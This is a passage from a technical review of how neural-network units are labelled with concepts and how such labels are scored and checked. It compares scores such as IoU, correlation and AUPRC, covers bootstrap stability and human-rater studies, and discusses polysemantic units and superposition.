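In general, if a share $\gamma$ of the inputs has the concept, doubling the labels lowers accuracy from 1 to $1-\gamma$ and IoU from 1 to $\gamma/(2\gamma) = 1/2$. The loss in accuracy shrinks towards zero as the concept gets rarer, but the loss in IoU stays the same. This matters in practice because each ImageNet class is rare in the validation images, and sparse autoencoder units are rarely active.

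The limit of 0.001 is arbitrary, but Oikarinen and colleagues found that mostly the same scores passed when the limit was ten times larger or smaller. When they replaced the random changes with narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a hierarchy of English words, the five scores that had passed still passed.

### Which scores pass

Of the 18 scores, only correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU pass both tests. The first two columns of numbers below show the share of real units whose score fell, averaged over the eight settings. The last column comes from a separate experiment on units with known concepts.

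| Score | Fell when labels were halved | Fell when labels were doubled | Result on known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.757 |
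| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.695 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |

Recall never fell when the labels were doubled. It cannot fall, because extra labels can only increase the number of active inputs that have the concept. This is a serious problem for studies that show people a unit's top images and ask whether a label fits, because these studies measure recall or something close to it.

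Inverse AUC and MAD have the opposite bias, towards narrow labels. The butterfly unit shows how this can happen. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that best separated monarchs from other photographs. They scored each threshold by the share of monarchs above it minus the share of other photographs above it, and the best score was 0.82 out of a possible 1. But there were about 580 times as many other photographs as monarchs, so nearly all the photographs above that threshold showed something else, and "monarch butterfly" is far too narrow a description of what activates the unit at that level.

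*CLIP-Dissect* uses soft WPMI, a variant of WPMI. WPMI itself passed with some settings and failed with others, so Oikarinen and colleagues call their results for it inconclusive.

The experiment on known concepts mostly used output units, as in the tests of INVERT and *CLIP-Dissect*. It scored every unit with every candidate label and ranked all the pairs. The result is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every wrong one, and close to 0 if the ranking is random. The experiment had ten setups. The caption of the results table gives eight, but the paper's text and appendix both give ten, and averaging the ten in the appendix produces the published figures.

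Recall depends heavily on the list of candidates, which the averages don't show. For the 1,000 ImageNet output units of a vision transformer, recall scored 0.999. No class in that list contains another, so it has no overly broad labels like "animal" for the pets unit. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories, with a unit for each, recall fell to 0.083, while correlation fell only to 0.940.

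AUPRC ranked first and correlation second in the three setups where SigLIP supplied the concept vectors. This matters for the many methods that now use a pretrained model as the concept source.

### What the checks leave out

Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing is necessary but not sufficient for a score to be reliable. They also apply the pass rule to averages, so a score can pass despite doing badly in some settings. For the output units of a scene classifier, halving the labels lowered F1 and IoU in only 57 per cent of cases, and AUPRC in 84 per cent. If a score had to exceed 90 per cent in each of the eight settings, only correlation and cosine would pass.

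Cosine has a separate flaw, which Oikarinen and colleagues demonstrate by adding 1 to every activation. This changes nothing important about a unit, since the next layer could cancel it by adjusting a constant of its own. But the activations of the pets unit become 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, whose cosine is 0.89 with "pet" and 0.95 with "animal". In an experiment on units that detect bird features, the same change lowered cosine's result on known concepts from 0.90 to 0.04 and left every other score as it was. (The paper's text gives different figures for this drop, from 0.99 to 0.01, but the conclusion is the same.)

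That makes correlation the safest of the 18, though a few extremely large activations can dominate it. AUC uses only the order of the activations and, as *LINE* points out, is robust to outliers.

The evidence is weaker for hidden units, which are the ones people most want to label. Nobody knows their correct concepts, so in tests on these units Oikarinen and colleagues treated the class or broader category with the highest IoU as correct. This probably favors IoU and F1 in those tests. The experiment on known concepts avoids the problem by leaving out ordinary hidden units, but the researchers acknowledge that output units may behave differently from hidden ones.

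IoU passes both tests but can still be misleading, because it tends to rise as a logical formula gets longer, and the size of the unit's mask limits how high it can go. The tests compare a correct label with a damaged version of it, so they do not show how high a score must be before the label is useful. They also do not show how a score behaves when the concept vector contains errors, because Oikarinen and colleagues ran them only with the datasets' own labels.

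### Samples that favour active inputs

Calculating a correlation over a whole dataset requires a concept value for every input, which is expensive if people or a large language model must supply them. Bills and colleagues, who had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, reduced the cost with top-and-random sampling, in which half the sample is inputs that strongly activate the unit and the other half is random inputs.

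Oikarinen and colleagues tested correlation on a sample of 25 inputs from the top 0.2 per cent and 25 random ones. Correlation fails the Extra Labels Test under this sampling, because the score falls for only 60 per cent of real units. Its result on known concepts drops from 0.877 to 0.661.

This happens because the sample rarely includes the inputs that would count against a broad label. Suppose one input in 1,000 has the concept. Doubling the number of positive labels then mislabels another 1 in 1,000 inputs. A random sample of 25 inputs contains at least one of these mislabelled inputs only about 2.5 per cent of the time, and otherwise the sample usually looks the same as before. In the simulation with perfect units, the score fell in only 2.7 per cent of cases. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues (2023) found fairly low F1 scores for labels that had scored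 very highly under Bills and colleagues' method.

Oversampling active inputs is harmless if one corrects for it. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025; also titled *Beyond Top Activations*) does this with importance sampling. It uses SigLIP to predict which inputs have the concept, then more often chooses inputs that should contribute a lot to the correlation. Each chosen input is weighted by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability, so an input that was ten times as likely to be chosen counts a tenth as much. This reached a similar error to uniform sampling with about one thirtieth of the labels. If SigLIP's predictions are poor, the estimated correlation becomes noisier, but the weights still correct for the uneven sampling.

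### Generated images and narrow labels

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) doesn't require a labelled dataset. It generates images from a unit's label, records the unit's activations on them, and compares these with its activations on ordinary photographs. The scores are inverse AUC and a version of MAD. LINE, which still used CoSy in 2026, describes this version as divided by the standard deviation of the activations on the photographs.

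The generated images count as having the concept and the photographs as lacking it. But if the label is "dog" and the photographs come from ImageNet, many of them show dogs, so the concept vector has missing labels. A score that fell sharply because of them would penalise a correct label for the unit. Inverse AUC and MAD change little when labels are missing, which makes them suitable for this comparison but also biases them towards narrow labels. If a unit responds equally to all dogs, pictures generated from "dalmatian" will activate it as strongly as pictures generated from "dog", and both labels will score about the same.

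Oikarinen and colleagues suggest having a second model check all the images for the concept, including the photographs. Another option is to measure precision on generated images and recall on existing ones, then combine them into F1. They also tried combining other pairs of scores with opposite biases. The harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC passed both tests on simulated perfect units, but on the hidden units of a ResNet-50, this score fell in 89 per cent of cases when labels were halved, just short of the limit.

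### Saliency and selectivity

All these scores compare a unit with one concept at a time. A unit that matches "heart failure" well may match twenty other diagnoses equally well, which makes the label misleading. Morcos and colleagues noted a related weakness in their index, which is low for a unit that carries a little information about every class. They therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

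Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, use mutual information to define two measures. *Saliency* is meant to show how strongly a unit is associated with a concept, and *selectivity* how far the association is limited to that concept. For saliency, they find the share of units whose mutual information with the concept is at least as high as this unit's, and take the negative logarithm:

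$$\text{saliency}(k,t) = -\log p_{k,t}, \qquad \text{selectivity}(k,t) = \frac{\text{saliency}(k,t)}{\sum_{t'} \text{saliency}(k,t')}$$

A unit with saliencies of 6, 1 and 1 for three concepts has a selectivity of 6/8, or 0.75, for the first.

Knauer and Rodner applied the measures to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, using records from a hospital emergency department. The concepts were diagnostic codes. Selectivity never exceeded 0.73, and they concluded that they had found no grandmother cells. The most salient and selective pair of unit and concept was statistically significant in two of the four prediction tasks.

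This form of saliency depends on rank, so it can be high even when the association is weak. TabPFN had 2,304 units, and the top unit for any concept scores log(2,304), or 7.74, even if all the units are random. In one task, a unit reached this maximum for transport accidents, but its selectivity was only 0.30 and the result was not significant.

*ConceptTracer*, which Knauer and Rodner published with Beinrucker three months later, redefines saliency as the mutual information itself, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Selectivity is the concept's share of the unit's total. To test for chance, the program shuffles the patients' diagnoses many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as high. Fewer than 1 per cent of TabPFN's neurons were significantly salient and selective for a concept.

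Selectivity still depends on the list of concepts. A unit associated equally with every concept has a selectivity of 1/24 on the list of the 24 broadest diagnostic categories and 1/354 on the list of the 354 most specific ones, so values from the two lists are not directly comparable.

Neither measure was among the 18 that Oikarinen and colleagues tested. Mutual information would probably pass their tests on a perfect unit, since in the example with 10 positives in 10,000 it falls by about 54 per cent when the labels are halved and 18 per cent when they are doubled. But it ignores the direction of the association. A unit that becomes inactive whenever a patient has heart failure can have the same saliency as one that becomes active, so the label "heart failure" would not tell a user which response to expect.

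## Whether labels hold on new images and with human raters

A high agreement score means that a unit and a concept match on the images in the probing dataset. Someone who uses the label wants to know what the unit does on other images, and whether people would agree that those images show the concept.

### Changing the probing dataset

The best-known case of labels failing on new data comes from a language model, BERT. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons. For the same neuron, the top sentences from one collection of text could share a simple theme, while those from another shared a different one. A researcher with only the first collection would have been confident in a label that was wrong or at best incomplete. The same thing happened with directions in BERT's activation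 space, which combine the activations of many neurons.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the text collections, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. For example, a neuron that responds to numbers of any kind would seem to detect dates in history books and prices in catalogues. The other cause is that sentences with similar activations in BERT tend to have similar meanings, so the few that activate a neuron most can share a theme that the rest lack.

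Labels for image classifiers also depend on which images are used to produce them, and how many. In the test on output units described earlier, CLIP-Dissect's accuracy fell by about half when CIFAR-100 replaced the ImageNet photographs. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, CLIP-Dissect labelled the same hidden unit "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", and another "sculpture", "reptiles" or "python", as the number of ImageNet photographs varied between 100 and 50,000.

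### How far a score can be from its true value

The same paper defines two properties that a label should have. A label is *faithful* if its concept has a high agreement score over the whole population of images from which the probing dataset came, and *stable* if different probing datasets lead to the same label.

For faithfulness, the paper derives a limit on the gap between the score on the sample, $\hat s(c)$, and the true score, $s(c)$. It assumes that the probing images are independent random draws from the population and that the list of candidate concepts, $C$, is finite. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every concept $c$ in the list satisfies

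$$|\hat s(c) - s(c)| \le r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the risk of failure that the user accepts, $|C|$ is the number of candidates, and $r$ is a margin of error that depends on the score. For accuracy on $n$ images, it is

$$r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Dividing $\delta$ by $|C|$ accounts for picking the best of many candidates, one of which may have scored well by luck. If all candidates have the same margin $r$, the chosen label's true score is at most $2r$ below the highest true score among the candidates.

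Fewer images are useful for other scores. For IoU, $n$ becomes the number of images where the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. For inverse AUC, the formula multiplies $n$ by $\rho(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share of images with the concept.

This example uses the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with 1,000 candidate classes of 50 images each, and allows a 5 per cent risk of failure. If a unit is active on 250 images, 40 of which belong to the class under test, then the unit is active, the class is present, or both, on 260 images.

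| Score | Useful images | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50,000 | 0.01 |
| IoU | 260 | 0.14 |
| Inverse AUC | 50 | 0.33 |

The unit's IoU with the class is 40/260, or about 0.15, so the true value could be from about 0.01 to 0.30, which is a wide range for a dataset of 50,000 images.

The margins are conservative because they must hold for any unit and any list of concepts. For example, a unit with random activations has a true inverse AUC of 0.5 for every class, and the best of 1,000 classes would reach about 0.63 by chance, as estimated earlier for INVERT. That is an error of about 0.13, well below the 0.33 that the margin allows.

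Accuracy also had the smallest errors in the paper's simulations, but this is a poor reason to use it, because accuracy depends little on the label when a concept is rare. In a simulation where the unit was active on 5 per cent of inputs and the concept occurred in 0.1 per cent, the true accuracy was 0.951, while the IoU was 0.018.

The paper opens with a chest X-ray model in which a unit seems to represent lung opacity but responds to a hospital's markings. The bound would not necessarily expose this mistake. If most X-rays with these markings also show lung opacity, "lung opacity" will have a high score in the population as well as in the sample. The label would fail at another hospital, whose X-rays come from a different population.

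### Resampling the images

To measure stability, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations* uses the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique:

1. Draw images at random from the probing dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. Some images will occur several times, and about 37 per cent will be missing.
2. Label the unit using the new set.
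3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each label wins.
4. Collect the labels, starting with the most frequent, until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

The user gets a short list of plausible labels instead of one. For CLIP-Dissect, the 100 repetitions added only about 30 per cent to the running time, because the networks process each image only once.

The next table gives averages over the units of three image classifiers. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-Base is a convolutional network from 2022.

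| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs won by the most frequent label, CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Runs won by the most frequent label, Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Labels needed to cover 90% of runs, CLIP-Dissect | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Labels needed to cover 90% of runs, Network Dissection | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

These changes are large, given that every run uses images from the same collection. CLIP-Dissect is probably sensitive to resampling because its score depends most on the few images that activate the unit most strongly, and each resample has a 37 per cent chance of leaving out the top one. The figures may overstate the problem, because a change from one word to a near-synonym counts as a different label.

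The paper suggests that Network Dissection is more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses the location of concepts in the image, but this does not explain why it was so unstable on ConvNeXt-Base. Stable labels are also not necessarily correct. Network Dissection was most stable on ViT-B/16, but its labels had a correlation of only 0.03 with the activations in a separate test on late units of that architecture, discussed below.

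The paper also proves a lower limit on the probability that the list of labels contains the right one. The proof requires the right concept to be among the candidates and its true score to exceed every other candidate's by a margin $\Delta$. In the IoU example above, the proof guarantees nothing unless $\Delta$ exceeds about 0.24, which is more than the label's entire score of 0.15. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although an oddity of the original images can affect all of them. The share of runs that a label wins is still worth reporting, since it takes little effort to compute and helps the user see when a label is fragile.

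Detecting the BERT illusion would require a second collection of text. A bootstrap resamples the original collection, which gives more text of the same kind, so a misleading label could score highest in every run.

### Images generated from the label

In *CoSy*, Kopf and colleagues instead generate the new images from the label. If a unit averages 5 on the generated images and 2 on ordinary photographs, where its standard deviation is 1.5, the label scores 2 on their version of MAD.

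Kopf and colleagues found that labels from INVERT and CLIP-Dissect generally did better than those from MILAN and FALCON. INVERT had some advantage because it chooses labels that maximise inverse AUC, though it does so on different images from those used in the evaluation.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) makes generated images part of its labelling method, SIEVE. The method first divides each unit's 99th-percentile activation by its median activation, and it does not label units with a low ratio because they do not respond much more to some images than to others. For the remaining units, it crops the 20 most activating images to the active region, groups similar crops, and uses CLIP to find two candidate labels for each group. It then generates images from each candidate and measures the *activation rate*, which reflects how reliably these images activate the unit.

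For one unit of a ResNet-18, the candidate labels "curly dense coat" and "small round beards" both came from images that strongly activated the unit. Only "curly dense coat" passed the check, with an activation rate of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for "small round beards".

In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had a mean activation rate of 86.3 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent for CLIP-Dissect and between 45 and 52 per cent for the other methods. The comparison with CLIP-Dissect is the basis for the claim that SIEVE's labels activate their units about 1.5 times as often as the previous best method's.

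Part of this advantage probably comes from the filtering itself, because SIEVE rejects labels with a low activation rate and is then scored on that same rate. In the ResNet-18 example, dropping the failed label raises the unit's average from 0.62 to 0.98 without any improvement in how the method finds labels. A fairer comparison would apply the same filter to CLIP-Dissect's labels.

SIEVE showed no large advantage over CLIP-Dissect on output units, whose true classes are known. With a list of 3,000 common words, SIEVE's labels had an average similarity of 0.455 to the true class names, against 0.446 for CLIP-Dissect. With the Broden concepts, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.454 and SIEVE 0.445. SIEVE's check is useful for removing labels that fail completely, but a high activation rate does not mean that a label is broad enough, because generated images favour narrow labels.

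### Asking people about more than the top images

Generated pictures cannot show what else activates a unit, so someone has to judge which ordinary images contain the concept, including images that barely activate the unit. Earlier studies mostly showed human raters only the images that activated the unit most. *Beyond Top Activations* (final version 2026) instead estimates the correlation between a unit's activations and human judgements over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

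Having people label every image would cost about $600 for a single pair of unit and label, or around $1 million for a few thousand units. The study therefore uses the importance sampling described in the previous section. Ideally, the chance of choosing image $x_i$ would be proportional to its contribution to the correlation:

$$q^*(x_i) \propto |\bar a_{ki}\,\bar c_{ti}|$$

The bars mean that the method has subtracted each list's mean and divided by its standard deviation. If one image in 1,000 has the concept, $\bar c_{ti}$ is 31.6 for that image and −0.03 for the others. An image with the concept should therefore be about 1,000 times as likely to be chosen as an image with the same activation but without the concept.

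The concept vector is unknown until the raters have labelled the images, so the method uses SigLIP's estimate instead. It draws 80 per cent of images according to this estimate and 20 per cent uniformly. The uniform draws give every image some chance of selection, even if SigLIP's estimate for it is wrong, and ensure that no image gets more than five times its normal weight in the final calculation. The estimated reduction in the number of images needed is a factor of about 13 in the final version, down from 30 in the 2025 version.

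The raters also make mistakes. On units with known ImageNet classes, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were wrong in about 23 per cent of their judgements. At that rate, a majority of three independent raters would be wrong about 13 per cent of the time. If one image in 1,000 had the concept, three such raters deciding by majority vote on each of 1,000 random images would wrongly mark about 134 of them as having it.

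The study reduces this problem with Bayes' rule, which combines the votes with a prior probability $\pi$ that the image has the concept. If $y$ out of $m$ raters say yes and each rater has an error rate of $\eta$, the entry in the concept vector is

$$\frac{\pi(1-\eta)^y\eta^{m-y}}{\pi(1-\eta)^y\eta^{m-y} + (1-\pi)\eta^y(1-\eta)^{m-y}}$$

The prior can be a fixed 0.05 for every image or SigLIP's own estimate for the image in question. With three raters and an error rate of 23 per cent, the formula gives:

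| Raters who say yes | Majority vote | Fixed prior of 0.05 | SigLIP prior of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.997 |

With the SigLIP prior, an image that SigLIP scores highly but only one of the three raters accepts gets a value of 0.73, which is higher than the value for an image that all three accept under the fixed prior. The version with the SigLIP prior therefore mixes human and machine judgement, and it depends heavily on SigLIP.

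To check the procedure, the researchers collected nine ratings for each of 600 images for ten ResNet-50 units and compared the results with ImageNet's own labels. The SigLIP prior worked better than the fixed one at the sample size they could afford, 180 images per unit with three raters each. In a simulation, the two techniques together achieved the same error as uniform sampling with majority votes at about one fortieth of the cost. They cut the price of the main study from about $90,000 to $2,160, or $2.16 for each of 1,000 pairs of unit and label.

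The estimates for single units are still rough. At this sample size, the expected error is about 20 per cent of the true correlation when using the SigLIP prior and 25 per cent when using the fixed prior, so a correlation of 0.20 would typically be off by 0.04 or 0.05. Averages over many units are more accurate. Better raters would also improve the estimates. On the validation units, agreement was 0.40 among the paid workers and 0.77 among three of the researchers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

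### Which labels predicted activations best

The main study covered 100 random units from the last stage of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. A preliminary comparison used SigLIP in place of raters to choose five methods, each limited to one concept per label. It eliminated Network Dissection, whose correlations were 0.12 on ResNet-50 and 0.03 on ViT-B/16, and MILAN, whose correlations were 0.09 and 0.02.

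The raters' votes then gave these average correlations:

| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

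Linear Explanations, the weighted-sum method of Oikarinen and Weng, ranked first throughout. It was used here with a single concept per unit, and with the SigLIP prior it averaged 0.21 over the two networks. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, it led because it was the only one of the five methods designed to explain the whole range of activations.

SigLIP may also have helped Linear Explanations, because this version of the method uses SigLIP to choose its labels and the study used SigLIP to interpret the votes. If SigLIP misclassifies an object, the same error can affect both the label and the test. With the fixed prior, Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks to 0.024 on ResNet-50 and 0.008 on ViT-B/16, and neither difference is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Its lead over the other three methods remains significant on both networks.

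Linear Explanations also ranked first in an earlier run with fewer images and raters, which Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2025. The other methods ranked less consistently, so the table is weak evidence about whether, say, INVERT is better than Describe-and-Dissect.

Another test scored the labels without raters or SigLIP. For each class in another image collection, the researchers chose the ResNet-50 unit whose label was closest in meaning to the class name, then measured how well that unit distinguished the class from the others. On CIFAR-10, the units chosen using labels from Linear Explanations had an average AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.751 for INVERT and 0.697 for Describe-and-Dissect. On the scenes of Places365, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect were nearly equal, at 0.727 and 0.726. Labels can therefore be somewhat useful on images unlike those used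 to produce them, even when their correlations are low.

### What a correlation of 0.2 means

A correlation of 0.2 means that the label accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in a unit's activation, which is too little to predict the activation on an arbitrary image well.

It does not mean that the unit ignores the concept, however. If a share $p$ of images has the concept, and the unit's average activation on them is $d$ standard deviations above its average on the others, the correlation is

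$$\rho = d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1 per cent of the validation images. Even if a unit's average activation on a class is five standard deviations higher than on other images, the correlation between its activation and the class label is only 0.16, because most of the variation in its activation occurs on the other 99.9 per cent of images.

A low score can also result from the unit itself. One ResNet-50 unit in the study responded to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept could describe it well. Several ViT-B/16 units had labels with correlations above 0.5, including one that seemed to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, make the same point about sparse autoencoders. They note that when a score depends on a written explanation, it is hard to separate the quality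 of the explanation from how interpretable the unit is. Every method in the study labelled the same units, so this difficulty affects the ranking of methods much less than it affects the figure of 0.2.

### Why language models did not win

Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA can write free-form descriptions, and MAIA can run its own experiments, yet both did worse than CLIP-Dissect, which picks a word from a list. MAIA took about 255 hours to label the ResNet-50 layer, while CLIP-Dissect took about five minutes.

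*Beyond Top Activations* gives two reasons. Both methods concentrate on images that strongly activate the unit, so their labels tend to be too specific to describe its weaker activations. The quality of the labels also varies more from unit to unit. MAIA produced the best label for one ResNet-50 unit, "vibrant green elements in nature", but for some others it returned only "undetermined selectivity".

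The choice of language models may have affected the results. Oikarinen and colleagues ran MAIA with GPT-4o and Describe-and-Dissect with Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024. Newer models might write fewer bad labels, but they would still write narrow ones if they received only the top images.

Whether a label should describe weaker activations depends on what the label is for. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2025) accepts that extreme activations are a good guide for many purposes but argues that labels based on them miss valuable information at lower levels. Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SuperActivators*, studied directions associated with chosen concepts and concluded that only the extreme end of the activations signals a concept reliably. These findings are compatible because weak activations can be too noisy to help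 detect dogs, for example, and still be needed to understand what a unit does on most images.

### Longer labels and other kinds of unit

The human study used only single-concept labels because raters would have had to judge every concept in a longer one. Oikarinen and colleagues used only SigLIP to compare longer labels, on 10,000 test images. This comparison included logical formulas, which the original work on weighted sums did not.

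On ResNet-50, weighted sums based on human labels had a correlation of 0.29 and used an average of 4.4 concepts per unit. INVERT's formulas of three concepts had a correlation of 0.23, and those of Compositional Explanations had 0.14. The clustered labels, with 15 concepts per unit, had 0.15. On ViT-B/16, the weighted sums averaged only about two concepts per unit and still did much better than the formulas, with 0.32 against 0.11 for INVERT.

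Extending Network Dissection's labels from one concept to three raised the correlation on ResNet-50 only from 0.12 to 0.14. This supports the earlier suspicion that much of the IoU gained with longer formulas does not come from describing the unit better. The formulas were also limited by their Broden concepts, which lack many of the animal species that an ImageNet network distinguishes.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested only late layers of two ImageNet classifiers, and they caution against applying their ranking to other networks. Methods based on Broden might do better on earlier layers, where colours and textures matter more, or on networks trained on scenes. Methods that use language models might do better on the units of sparse autoencoders, which tend to respond to fewer unrelated things, so their top images are a better guide to what else they respond to. Workers without specialist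 knowledge may also favour simple labels, and a study of medical units would probably need doctors as raters.

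## Whether single units are the right thing to label

One ResNet-50 unit in the study with human raters responded to both trains and invertebrates. No one-word label fits such a unit well, whichever images, concept source or score are used, so the unit may be the wrong thing to label. The 256 activations of a 256-channel layer describe the layer's state completely, but so do any 256 linearly independent weighted combinations of them. Researchers have disagreed since 2013 about whether individual channels match human concepts better than other combinations do.

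### Rotating a layer

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared single units with random directions. The activation of a direction $v$ on image $x$ is the weighted sum $\langle \phi(x), v\rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ lists the layer's activations. A single unit is the case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the images that most activated one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round lower stroke. The images that most activated one random direction were all 2s with a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that random directions are as meaningful as units, and that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole.

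They judged this by looking at the top images and did not compute a score. That is weak evidence, because images at the far end of any direction may have similar activations and therefore look alike. The same effect produced misleading themes in BERT.

Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison with Network Dissection. They multiplied the activations of the 256 channels in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer by a random rotation $Q$, a matrix that turns the axes without stretching anything. Each new unit is a weighted sum of all 256 channels. The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors than the original, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. If all directions were equally meaningful, the rotated layer would have matched about as many concepts as the original, though different ones.

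The rotation loses no information. Let $f(x)$ be the layer's activations and $g$ the rest of the network, so that the output is $g(f(x))$. The rotated layer is $r = Qf(x)$, and the transpose $Q^T$ reverses the rotation. One can therefore define a new upper part, $g'$, that turns the activations back before using them:

$$g'(r) = g(Q^T r) = g(Q^T Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The two networks give the same output for every image, although one has five times as many unique detectors in this layer.

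A layer with two units shows how this can happen. One unit is active on ten pictures of dogs and the other on ten pictures of cats. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (dog + cat)/√2 and (cat − dog)/√2:

| Pictures | Dog unit | Cat unit | First new unit | Second new unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dogs | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 10 cats | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| All others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

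Before the rotation, each unit has an IoU of 1 with its concept. Afterwards, the second new unit is still active only on cats. The first is active on all 20 animals, so its IoU is 10/20, or 0.5, for both "dog" and "cat". If that unit is labeled "cat", the layer has one unique detector instead of two. The next layer can still recover the original dog unit by subtracting the second new unit from the first and dividing by √2.

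If the list of concepts also includes "pet", the first new unit gets an IoU of 1 and the layer has two unique detectors again. The number of unique detectors therefore fell as much because the list lacked "pet" as because of the rotation.

Bau and colleagues take their result to mean that training aligns concepts with individual units. A plausible mechanism is that the activation function acts on each unit separately, which makes the unit axes different from other directions. The opposing view is that the number of detectors reflects a choice of coordinates and vocabulary, since the two networks compute the same function.

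Both views are partly right. The count depends on the choice of coordinates and words, but a missing word like "pet" probably explains little of the 80 per cent. In a random rotation of 256 channels, a typical weight is about 1/16, positive or negative, and few such mixtures would have a name in any language. Training makes the network's own axes match far more of a given list of human concepts than random axes do. But the experiment only compares units with random directions, so carefully chosen directions could match concepts better than units do.

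### Units that respond to unrelated things

The unit for trains and invertebrates is polysemantic, and researchers had described such units years earlier. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that neurons in two late layers of an image classifier tended to respond to a variety of concepts. The image that the paper's method generated to strongly activate one of these neurons was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in the classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

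*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) discusses two explanations. In one, a network spreads each concept over several neurons, as in the rotated layer above. In the other, called *superposition*, a layer represents more concepts than it has units, so the directions for the concepts cannot all be at right angles to each other.

Two units can represent three concepts if their activations are (1, 0) for a dog, (0, 1) for a cat and (1, 1) for a car. The next layer can then detect each concept with one weighted sum, replacing negative totals with zero:

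| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Dog: unit 1 − unit 2 | Cat: unit 2 − unit 1 | Car: unit 1 + unit 2 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each unit responds to two unrelated things, yet the next layer makes no mistakes on pictures of a single object. In the last row, the network mistakes a dog and a cat together for a car, an error called interference. If dogs and cats rarely appear together, this arrangement fits in an extra concept with few errors. No single word would describe unit 1 correctly, but a combined label such as "dog OR car" would.

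Polysemantic units also occur without superposition. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) studied a type of classifier called QPM, which typically assigns each class at most five final features, each with a weight of 1. This design rules out superposition in those features. When they trained a QPM on bird and car photographs, some features still responded to both. This is probably harmless as long as the bird and the car differ in their other features.

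Norrenbrock and colleagues split each mixed feature by grouping images according to which of the network's internal units were active. This separated birds from cars perfectly in every feature that had mixed them. On ImageNet, a QPM can return a list of possible classes that is guaranteed to include the right one for 88 per cent of images, and splitting the features made these lists 34 per cent shorter.

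### Finding better directions

If a concept is spread over several units, researchers can look for the combination that matches it best. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) learned a separate set of channel weights for each concept. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) summarizes such work as showing that several neurons together encode one concept and that one neuron helps to encode several concepts.

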